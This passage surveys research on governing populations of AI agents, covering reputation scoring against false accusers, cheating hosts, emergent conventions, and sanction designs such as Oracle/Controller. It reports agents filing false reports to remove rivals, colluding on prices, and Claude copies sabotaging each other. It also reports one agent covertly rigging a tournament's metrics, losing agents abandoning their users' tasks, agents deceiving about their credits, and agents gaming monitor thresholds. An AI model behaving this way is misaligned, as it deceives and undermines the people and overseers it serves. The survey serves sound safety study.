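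Each setting has written norms, such as a ban on deceptive advertising, and agents may report one another for breaking them. Under the simplest rule, the platform immediately removes any reported agent, and a removed agent earns nothing more.

Half of the agents in each run were bad actors of one of two kinds. Some had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to marketing, chatbots or fish. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely. The other bad actors had instructions that ranged from winning at any cost to using reports as a weapon.

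The badly trained agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports, although nobody had trained them to. Some wrote down their motive, including one that reported the maker of a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Because of these false reports, the simplest rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in both settings.

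In the fishing setting, agents with the same bad training filed mostly accurate reports. Agents that overfish do the most damage to everyone else's catch, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the real offenders. In the marketing setting, removing a rival helps an agent whether or not the rival has broken a rule. Fishing agents instructed to win at any cost did not distinguish offenders from others, and they reported so many agents that few were left in the fishery after three rounds.

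The rate of false reports was about the same with 16 agents as with 64, but it rose with the amount of bad training. Agents built on a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly. A few agents also sent private messages threatening rivals with reports or asking others to file them.

### Scoring the accusers

One remedy is to check a report before acting on it. In the version that Ye and Steinhardt call Checked, a very small language model reviews what the accused did in the last three rounds, and the platform removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. But checking every report uses computing power, and a liar whose report fails can file another in the next round without penalty. A harsher version, Backfire, also removes any agent whose report fails the check. This gets rid of persistent liars, but also honest agents that make one mistake or that the checker misjudges.

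The other two versions keep a reliability score for each accuser. The Maghribi traders did this informally when they discounted an accuser known for false claims. The platform does it as follows:

1. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3.
2. When an agent files a report, the platform adds its score to a suspicion total for the accused.
3. When the total reaches 2/3, the checker examines the accused, and the platform removes it if there is a clear violation.
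4. The platform updates the score of every agent that contributed a report, and sets the suspicion total back to zero.

In the version called RepVote, an agent with *v* confirmed reports and *f* rejected ones has a score of

(2 + *v*)/(3 + *v* + *f*).

One report from a new agent is therefore enough to start a check. After one false report, the agent's score falls to 2/4, so its next report does not start a check by itself. But an agent can lie occasionally and keep its influence, because two true reports make up for each false one.

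EscRepVote closes this gap by penalizing each further false report more heavily. The first counts as 3 rejected reports, the second as 6 and the third as 9. A new agent's score is 2/6 after one false report and 2/12 after two. The table gives the number of true reports an agent needs to keep its starting score, with a fixed triple penalty for comparison.

| False reports | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
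|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An agent that files 300 reports could include 100 false ones under RepVote, but only nine under EscRepVote, and still end with its starting score.

Escalation eventually penalizes honest agents too. If an agent is wrong in one report out of 20, it makes its sixth mistake after about 120 reports, when it has 114 true reports but needs 126. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds. A platform that ran for years would have to let old mistakes expire, or its most active honest reporters would lose their influence.

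### No rule wins everywhere

The best mechanism removed half as many good agents as the simplest rule while removing the same share of bad ones. Ye and Steinhardt also scored how well each mechanism separates good agents from bad ones over a whole run. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The table covers the badly trained agents and those with explicit instructions to misuse reports.

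| Mechanism | Marketing, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Marketing, instructed | Chatbots, instructed | Fishing, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
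| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

Backfire did best against agents that openly used reports as a weapon, because every false report put them at risk of removal. Against the badly trained chatbots it did worse than chance. EscRepVote reduces an agent's influence for a false report instead of removing the agent, so it works more slowly but does less harm to honest agents. It ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad actor, and its lowest score was 1.77. A platform that does not know what kind of liar it faces would do better with EscRepVote.

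These results depend on a fixed population, in which no agent could leave and return under a new name. On an open platform, an agent could do this to restore its score to 2/3. Agents also saw who had been removed but not who had filed the reports, so they had no clear target for revenge. The calculations about careful liars assume that an agent lies at a constant rate, but one that watched its own score and adjusted how often it lied might do better.

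*Breaking the Secret* (2026), which deals with agents that plot together, describes a different defence against false accusers. The system manager accepts a report only if the accused agents go on to act as the report predicted. An accuser therefore gains nothing by inventing a plot, but the manager has to wait for more evidence, and the method doesn't work for an offence that is already over.

In all these designs, the agents make the accusations, but a single party checks the reports, keeps the scores and removes offenders. Ye and Steinhardt gave that party a weak checker but no reason to cheat.

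### Punishment and prevention under an honest host

Hyland-Wood and colleagues simulated a smaller version of the town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) created for *Emergence World*, where nobody enforced the laws. The smaller town had ten agents, all running on Grok, and most of their crimes were intimidation. The four studies included 79 runs. In the first three studies, one honest program ran the town and judged every report.

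Signing every action did little by itself to reduce crime. In the first study, there were about 12 crimes per run without signatures and 9 with them, and the numbers varied widely between runs. When software also checked each action against a rule and blocked crimes, no crimes occurred. When the software instead allowed a limited number of crimes, no run exceeded its limit. But in one run the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and turned to punching, so a ban has to cover a crime's substitutes too. Preventing crime also did not guarantee survival, since most of the agents in one of the three crime-free runs ran out of energy and died.

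The second study compared prevention with punishment. Over five runs, there were 191 crimes with no enforcement and none with prevention. With punishment, there were 267 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when it came from the signed record. Agents could report a crime only at the police station, and they reported 16% of crimes in the witness version and 4% in the signed-record version. The third study let them report from anywhere, and about a third of crimes led to a report. There were 154 crimes with witnesses and 118 with the signed record.

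Sanctions did not stop the main offender, an agent called Anchor, but they might not have stopped a purely calculating agent either. Intimidating someone brought 80 points of influence, which raised an agent's pay, and a proven report cost 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, the expected penalty was about

0.33 × 210 ≈ 69,

which is less than the gain. To make the two equal, agents would have had to report 38% of intimidation. With witnesses, whose reports of intimidation succeeded 49% of the time, they would have had to report 78%.

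The study therefore did not test a penalty that outweighed the crime. Anchor might have ignored such a penalty as well, because its profile told it to create conflict and it treated being reported as more conflict. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof depended on witnesses and 11 when it came from the record. They may have responded to the certainty of proof or just to their prompts, which stated that proof was certain. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Prevention avoids this problem because it does not need anyone to report.

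Other models do respond to penalties, but mentioning a weak penalty can make them comply less often. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), twelve models chose a supplier for a company. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with a legally required environmental certificate charged $5,200. When the prompt stated the requirement firmly, Gemini 3 Flash always complied. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied only 34% of the time. When audits were likely and the fine was $7,200, it always complied. Under the weak penalty, Gemma 4 31B fell from 100% to 48%, while five of the twelve models stayed at 100%.

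Okamoto and colleagues also tested Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from the same family as Anchor's. It complied 8% of the time when the prompt described the law neutrally and mentioned the weak penalty, and 92% of the time when the prompt added that another company had been fined. These were single decisions, and no agent was itself punished. Still, the result suggests that Anchor's indifference came more from its profile than from the underlying model.

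In a public goods game reported in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option of costly punishment lowered contributions in four of nine models, and contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most.

### A host that favours its own agents

For the fourth study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the ten agents at random among three organisations, A, B and C. Organisation C had four agents, including Anchor. The study combined prevention with punishment and compared two ways of organising them.

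In the central version, C ran the platform. Its software blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. In the distributed version, all three organisations held a shared record and checked every action with their own software. An agent's action took effect only if the two organisations other than its own accepted it. Only those two judged reports against the agent, and both had to confirm a report for it to succeed.

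C was honest in five runs of each version and cheated in five. When it cheated, it exempted its own agents from the rules, hid their crimes and accused innocent agents of the other organisations. The experimenters scripted the cheating, so C's agents did not choose it.

| | Crimes by C's agents | Crimes refused | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | 69 | – |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
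| Shared record, all honest | 0 | 88 | – |
| Shared record, C cheating | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

An honest central host prevented crime as well as the shared record did. The cheating host allowed 71 crimes, upheld none of the agents' 42 complaints, and made 55 false accusations, sanctioning an innocent agent each time. With the shared record, A and B refused every crime that C tried to allow, and no false accusation succeeded.

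The cheating also hurt C's other agents, because the host left them unprotected when it shielded Anchor. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against other agents of C, and C's agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints.

### How the victims responded

Contrary to what Hyland-Wood and colleagues expected, the agents of A and B neither stopped reporting when their complaints had no effect nor struck back. They suffered 11 crimes on the first day and 21 on the second, and their complaints rose from 3 to 24. They attempted about as many crimes against C's agents as they had under the honest host. No agent proposed expelling any of C's agents, though the town's rules allowed it.

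This is a problem for theories in which victims keep an enforcer honest. In the law merchant model, a judge who extorts traders risks losing fees because the traders may stop using the court. The agents in the town put no such pressure on the host.

But their instructions may explain some of this. The prompt told every agent that the record would prove any reported crime, so the agents of A and B had been told to trust a system that was cheating them. They also had only two days to discover the cheating and no other town to move to. Agents that could compare several hosts, or that remembered earlier dealings, might respond differently.

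### Who has to be honest

The difference between 71 crimes and none follows from the design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. A host that exempts its own agents will let their crimes through, while an organisation with no say in its own case cannot acquit itself. They listed these outcomes in advance as checks that the experiment was working, and their hypotheses were only about how the agents would react. The runs show that the software worked as intended, in a test run by its own designers. The agents had no means of attacking the record itself.

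The protection also depended on A and B being honest. If A had secretly sided with C, B alone could still have blocked C's crimes, because an action needed the consent of both other organisations. But A could have refused to confirm true reports against C's agents. A and C could also have confirmed false reports against B's agents, unless someone insisted on seeing the signed evidence. With only two organisations, a single dishonest one could do this alone.

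Requiring everyone's consent also lets any organisation block the legitimate actions of the others, though C did not try this in the study. Even without malice, more legitimate actions fail or have to wait as membership grows. With ten organisations, nine have to accept each action, and if each of them is offline 1% of the time, about 9% of legitimate actions are affected. A majority rule would reduce these failures, but a harmful action would then need only five dishonest or mistaken organisations to accept it, instead of nine.

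The distributed version also kept one central part, a single honest program that ran the town, collected the organisations' answers and carried out the result. The study did not test a central host under outside supervision. If an auditor had held a second copy of the log, C could not have erased crimes unnoticed, and the organisations might have got much of the protection without checking every action themselves.

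### Officials that become corrupt without a script

In the fourth study, the experimenters wrote the cheating into the host's software, so the results don't show how often an AI system in charge would cheat by itself. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave agents the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a court, and let them run simulated states. Nothing in the simulation prompted them to be corrupt. Another language model then searched the transcripts for bribery, fraud, favouritism and similar abuses. The table gives the number of runs with at least one clear case.

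| Model | Central planning | Mixed economy, elected parliament | Separated powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 6 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government usually matters more than the model, and that distributed oversight suppresses corruption. The results only partly support the second claim. Both models did best under the elected parliament, but Claude did much worse with separated powers, where a legislature, courts and an audit office could check the executive, than under central planning. The three systems also had different economies and between 21 and 28 agents, so the study cannot isolate the effect of dividing authority. One small model, Qwen 3.5 4B, was corrupt in all 30 of its runs, regardless of the system.

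The study shows that an AI official may abuse its position without an order from its owner. So Cedar's honesty would not be enough if Cedar left enforcement to an agent it did not supervise.

### One rulebook for every checker

The three organisations in the town checked one another's actions, but they all applied the same rules, which the experimenters had written. *CoordX Types* (Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson, 2026) explains that the rules are a short document that each party runs on its own computer. Parties identify the document by a digital fingerprint of its exact text, so nobody can alter the rules secretly, and the same entries always lead to the same verdict. No party has to trust another's verdict, but each has to accept the rules before it joins.

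Distributed checking therefore does not protect against a bad rule. If Cedar wrote a rule that put its own orders first whenever chips ran short, Alder's and Birch's software would follow the rule and approve every order that jumped the queue. To correct the rule, someone would have to publish a new document and persuade everyone to adopt it, the same difficulty the ten companies had with their outdated reporting format.

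The rules also leave some decisions open. A verdict may depend only on an entry and what came before it, so that later entries cannot change it. If Alder and Birch claim the last batch of chips at the same moment, both claims can be valid. The software can mark them as disputed but does not choose between them, so the companies still need an arbitrator or a vote.

Some offences look like permitted actions. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that agents in the town could still mislead one another in ordinary messages, which no rule blocked. Birch's inflated declaration would get through in the same way.

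## What populations of AI agents do without an enforcer

Most of the experiments described so far gave agents an enforcer or some other mechanism against cheating. Without either, populations of agents still often settle on shared behavior, but nothing ensures that the behavior is good or that it will last.

### Agreeing on a name

In a *naming game*, two agents each choose a name for something and score points if they choose the same one. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with 24 agents at a time, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama:

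1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. Otherwise, both lose 50.
4. The game continues with another random pair, and each agent remembers its last five meetings.

The prompt told agents to maximise their own points and did not mention a wider population. Agents that chose at random would match in one meeting out of ten and lose 35 points per meeting on average. Yet with three of the four models, the whole population was using the same letter by about round 15. Populations of 200 also reached agreement.

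This convention needs no enforcer, because an agent that abandons it loses 50 points instead of gaining 100. The naming game therefore shows that agents can coordinate without a central enforcer, but not that they can restrain themselves in a social dilemma, where an agent gains by breaking the rule.

A population can also favour an option that its members do not. When Llama 3.1 agents had to choose between Q and M, populations tended to settle on M, although the agents' first choices were almost evenly divided. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed this tendency, because it came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M next chose M 85% of the time, but an agent that had played the same rounds in the opposite order chose Q only 45% of the time.

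Flint Ashery and colleagues then added committed agents that always used a different letter from the settled one. In human experiments, about 25% of a group has to be committed to overturn a convention. Among language models, the figure ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the population had settled on.

Group size also affects which convention a population adopts. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had populations of agents choose between pairs of words. Larger populations were more consistent across trials in which word they chose, and above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, though for large populations the researchers simulated the models' choices from stored probabilities.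 A convention that varies between small trials may therefore become predictable in a large deployment, and it may not be the one individual agents preferred.

### Generosity and punishment

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies a game in which agents do have a reason to defect. In each round of the *donor game*, one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, which receives twice that amount. The two never meet again, so giving benefits the donor only if it leads other agents to give to it. The donor can see how much the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, how much the agent it gave to had given before that, and so on for up to three steps.

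In each generation of Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, 12 agents played 12 rounds. The richer half survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' advice. They ran each model five times, for ten generations each time. Cooperation rose substantially in three of the five Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs and fell in all five GPT-4o runs. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation sometimes rose and then collapsed.

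The three successful Claude populations gave away between 50% and 54% of their resources in the first generation, while the two unsuccessful ones gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold, though five runs are too few to establish one. If they are right, small differences at the start can determine whether a population ends up rich or poor.

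In another version, agents could also punish a recipient by spending resources to take away twice the amount they spent. Claude agents did this in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option, while Gemini agents did it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

Agents may also punish the wrong party. In Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami's *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024), seven GPT-4 agents took a test and could cheat to gain about 30 points. They then discussed the results, and any agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another. In the group whose prompts made agents bold and vengeful, the ten runs varied widely. In two, nearly everyone cheated, and agents that punished cheating were punished for disrupting order. In two others, a cheater took revenge on an honest agent that had punished another cheater. Two more runs had no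 punishment.

Horiguchi and colleagues describe the punishment of punishers as a kind of metanorm. It resembles the one in the earlier example of the ten buyers, but it protects cheating instead of honesty. Once most agents cheat, an honest agent that punishes a cheater loses 20 points and risks losing another 90.

These models are now old, and more recent ones nearly always defected in the tests by Tewolde and colleagues when no mechanism was available. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) raises a more lasting objection, which is that the researchers in all three experiments told agents what to value by giving them points or resources to maximise. The results show that language models can maintain a norm when they have a reason to, but not which norms they would form by themselves. A company's purchasing agent, by contrast, may be told only to get a good deal, with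 no score to define one.

### When agents follow the majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents no points. They repeatedly picked one agent from a group of 50, showed it which of two opinions each of the others supported, and asked for its own. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the chance that an agent supported the first opinion was close to

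½ × {1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]},

where *m* is the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second, *β* is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own preference for the first opinion. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the chance rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose *β* is 2. The table gives the chance that an agent chooses the opinion its model prefers.

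| Model's preference | Group evenly divided | Only 10% of the group hold the preferred opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (*h* = 0.1) | 60% | 6% |
| Strong (*h* = 0.5) | 88% | 23% |

With the weak preference, an opinion held by 10% of the group attracts only 6% of the agents that choose again, so its share shrinks until hardly any agent holds it. With the strong preference, it attracts 23%, so its share recovers. A group can therefore keep an opinion that most of its members would reject if the group were evenly divided. According to De Marzo and colleagues, this could happen with about 60% of the opinion pairs for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model.

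An attacker can also push a group into such a state and leave. In one test, 35 stubborn agents joined a group of 50 and then withdrew. The group kept the opinion they had brought, although no agent remembered the stubborn agents. Even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect when the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels. De Marzo and colleagues warn that small numbers of attackers could tip a population, but 35 is a large number relative to a group of 50. They call a group "misaligned" when it supports the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split, but the opinion it supports is not necessarily the worse one.

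Under distributed enforcement, agents might judge a case by looking at how others have judged it. A majority verdict would then be weaker evidence, much as it is when the agents' errors are correlated. Collecting each agent's verdict before it sees the others' would remove this source of conformity.

### Five towns with the same constitution

*Emergence World* comes closer to simulating a whole society. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents and a constitution that banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Agents could propose laws and pass them with 70% of the vote. Reports of crimes had no effect, unlike in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' later version. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

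| Town | Agents alive at the end | Violence | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | Medium | 15 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | 0 | 4 |

All the Grok agents died within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but never voted on anything, and they ran out of energy and died too.

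The Claude town governed itself without any theft, violence or arson. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues treat approval above 85% as a sign that voters are approving proposals with little scrutiny, although the number of votes suggests these agents took part actively. The same town also had the most confirmed deceptions, which a count of serious crimes would miss. Agents announced that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, while the ledger showed they still had some.

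Corrupt bargains mostly failed. Grok agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times, but across all five towns only two vote trades went through, and in one of these the seller publicly returned the payment. No bribe was completed. Agents that make a forbidden deal, like honest traders without a court, cannot force each other to deliver.

In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. The drop in rule-breaking among Grok agents supports this, but the mixed town had only three of them, and their assigned roles may have contributed. The evidence that agents behave worse around rule-breakers is much weaker, since Claude agents committed no crimes in their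 own town and only three in 8,168 actions in the mixed one.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and report that the broad outcome stayed the same, but their figures come from one representative run per town. They also used cheaper models instead of each company's best. The study shows how much outcomes can differ under the same unenforced rules, but these limits make it an unreliable ranking of the companies' models.

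### Warnings and spam on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agents within a month. These agents belong to many different people, unlike those in a simulated town. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for language that urges action, such as "run" or "must", and found it in 18.4% of them. Replies to these posts were more likely than replies to other posts to contain warnings such as "unsafe" or "don't do this".

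This may be an early form of distributed enforcement, but a keyword search cannot reliably distinguish dangerous advice from harmless advice. The data included only 5,712 comments, so at least 85% of the posts had no recorded reply. Manik and Wang could not tell whether agents had followed any of the instructions.

*MoltNet* (2026) found that whole communities objected when posts generated by an automated protocol spread through parts of the site. Of 60 communities that discussed these posts without having been overrun by them, half complained. But complaints only identify and condemn a breach, and someone still has to remove the posts or get the offender to stop.

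In *When Agents Talk*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) classified 228,684 posts made on the site over 17 days and judged 18.3% of them toxic, manipulative or malicious. Most of these were classed as manipulative, a category that 10a Labs says may be too broad. Malicious posts made up 1.5% of the total and included attempts to steal login details and to make agents run harmful commands. Two spam campaigns posted thousands of messages in short bursts, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute, which is too fast for agents that reply to one post at a time.

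It is unclear how much of this behaviour comes from the agents. Their owners write the files that set their beliefs and posting rules, and people can post through agents' accounts. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes an analysis of the site's first three days that could not clearly separate human writing from AI writing. Moltbook is therefore better evidence about an open network of agents and their owners than about norms that agents develop alone. An enforcer on such a network would have to deal with the owners as well as the agents.

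### A contest with self-serving rules

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested what agents do when they share a resource or receive conflicting instructions. In one experiment, agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried only to get its own work done, and together they flooded the system with requests. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

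In a pricing game, agents coordinated very well at their customers' expense. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one still matched each other's prices by watching the public listings.

In the most revealing test, three copies of the same Claude model had incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They soon began to sabotage one another. Some disabled the others' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, or disguised their own code as a rival's.

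Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts with each model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or did not end within the four-hour limit. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce. But the most capable models sometimes locked the others out before making peace, so a truce did not always mean they had avoided force.

In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. In one case, the agent assigned to use Rust helped set the terms. Its written reasoning shows that it looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It also reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". Rust won, and the other two agents accepted the result and gave up their tasks.

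The agents wrote a rule, judged the outcome and kept to it without an enforcer, but the rule favoured the agent that helped write it. The two losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement the agents had negotiated among themselves.

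## Designs for governing many AI agents

The agents in that tournament had to invent their rules during a conflict. Several research groups have proposed ways to settle rules and enforcement beforehand. Their designs range from a single program that polices all the agents to a procedure for agents to agree on values without a central authority.

### A public ladder of penalties

The most centralized design comes from a pair of papers from January 2026, both titled *Institutional AI*. Its core is a *governance graph*, a map of the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. An agent starts as Active and can fall to Warning, Fined and Suspended, with paths back to Active. A public file, the *manifest*, sets out the graph, the evidence that triggers each move and the size of each penalty. Two programs apply it. The *Oracle* compares public data with the manifest's thresholds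 and opens a case when an agent crosses one. The *Controller* changes the agent's standing, using only the moves listed in the manifest, imposes the penalty and records it in a permanent log. The designers write the rules and their software does the other three jobs, so all four are centralized.

The second *Institutional AI* paper tests the design in a *Cournot market*, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. It imitates an earlier study in which two firms sell two goods. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity of that good, and each firm can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, each earns about 1,440 per round and the price of each good is about 63. If each firm makes only the good that costs it 40, each earns 1,800 and the price is 70.

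The lowest fine in the trial was 35% of a round's profit, or 630 for a firm earning 1,800. The firm gains about 360 by colluding, so this fine deters collusion if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. The highest fine took the whole profit, which would deter collusion even if the firm paid in only one round out of five.

The trial compared this system against two alternatives, no governance and a written constitution in the prompt that forbade collusion. Each of the three arrangements had 90 runs, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in matched and mixed pairs. The collusion score, from 0 to 4, measures how far the firms had divided the market between them.

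| | No governance | Written constitution | Oracle and Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Firms' total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The constitution made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The Oracle and Controller reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

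But the threat of fines was not enough to make the firms comply. The Controller imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The Oracle also monitored concentration and specialisation, the two measures that make up the collusion score, so firms could have learned to look less specialised without competing much harder. The paper warns that agents may game fixed thresholds. Profits fell by 16%, but partly because of the fines, so the fall does not measure how much customers gained.

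Suspension, the final step in the system's escalating sanctions, suits this market badly because suspending one of two firms gives the other a monopoly. The system approved only 12 suspensions and refused 244. A regulator with similar escalating sanctions came third of eight arrangements in the marketplace study by Ng and Shen.

*Institutional AI* also argues that a graph is easier to check than the agents it governs. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs that might behave badly together, but designers need to check the graph only once. However, that check must show that every penalty exceeds the gain from the breach it punishes, and a hundred agents may find more profitable schemes than two agents would.

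### Telling agents the rule or blocking the breach

A written constitution worked much better in the first experiments of POLIS, a research programme described in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent at company Alpha has a confidential file and a task to complete. A specialist at company Beta would do the most valuable work, but the agent may send Beta the file only with approval or after an authorised removal of sensitive material. The experiment gradually lowered the payoff for doing the work internally from 10 to 2, while the payoff for using Beta stayed at 10. Each arrangement ran for 384 episodes.

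| Arrangement | Episodes with a breach | Tasks completed within the rules |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed constitution in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule and the file's original permission in the prompt | 7 | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the file's original restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

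The first guard was deliberately given a weakness. In some scenarios, an ordinary change such as relabelling the file made the file look unrestricted, so the guard let it through. All 22 breaches happened this way, and DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them. The second guard ignored such changes and let a file through only after approval or an authorised removal of sensitive material.

The constitution and the second guard both prevented every breach. No agent attempted one under the constitution, while agents under the guard made attempts in 51 episodes. The guard blocked them all, and in 44 of those episodes the agent went on to complete the task within the rules. A guard like this can therefore contain a model that ignores its instructions, which a constitution cannot do.

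The result probably differs from the Cournot trial's because obeying required a smaller sacrifice and the offence was clearer. Alpha's agent could always ask for approval and earn 9 instead of 10, and the constitution named the forbidden act and the usual excuses for it. A firm in the Cournot example gives up a fifth of its profit by competing, and collusion is a pattern that both firms create together over many rounds. Even in POLIS, zero breaches in 384 episodes is compatible with a true rate of almost 1%, or thousands of breaches in a million tasks.

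In another POLIS experiment, four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the software capped each request at 30. Abdullah X varied whether the agents could see the cap. When agents needed less than 30 and were told to maximise everyone's welfare, they made 16 of 256 requests for exactly 30 with the cap visible, compared with 2 of 256 with it hidden. Also telling them to request only what the task needed reduced this to zero. Cedar might likewise encourage some exaggeration just by publishing a maximum order.

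Without a cap, GPT-4.1 Mini agents divided the computing power less efficiently when they shared the goal of total welfare than when each aimed at its own payoff. Some agents with the shared goal asked for enough to cover everyone's tasks. Abdullah X noticed this only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis.

### A market with walls

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) worry more about what a network of agents can do together than about one agent's breach. They argue that AGI may first appear as a *patchwork*, a group of agents that have general intelligence only as a group. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth coordinate the work. Tests of single models would not reveal what the group can do. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching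 for groups that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

Their proposal has four layers of defence: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring and regulation. In the first layer, agents trade in a market cut off from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. They get outside data through vetted gateways, and a person checks their outputs before they affect the real world. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper led by Tomašev, calls such markets *sandbox economies* and says that high-risk sectors may need a fully sealed one for testing.

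The operator of such a market writes its rules and controls what enters and leaves it, but part of the enforcement is distributed, because agents with bad reputations lose business. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the layers protect best if they fail independently, but monitors built on similar models may share blind spots, as AI judges do. Human checks are also hard to sustain when agents work faster than people can review their work.

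### Values above laws

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) plans for agents that meet on the open internet, where no operator controls which agents enter or leave. It follows the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who thought every viable society must obtain resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each of these functions into the same four, which gives sixteen kinds of institution, including separate ones for legislating, enforcing and judging.

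The institution that preserves ultimate values is at the top of the hierarchy. Human values limit the norms that the community can adopt, the norms limit the laws, and the laws limit trade. Ruan compares this to a thermostat, whose setting controls the furnace but provides no heat itself. Code would enforce these limits on a blockchain, a shared ledger that can also run programs.

Ruan used the plan to assess the agents and services around OpenClaw, open-source software that many Moltbook agents run on. Of 64 functions, at most 19% had any publicly documented infrastructure, and nothing coordinated the existing institutions. OpenClaw therefore falls far short of Parsons's list, though the assessment doesn't show that an agent society needs everything on it. Ruan accepts that deceptive agents may treat institutions as obstacles to get around, and so offers the plan as a specification rather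 than a prediction.

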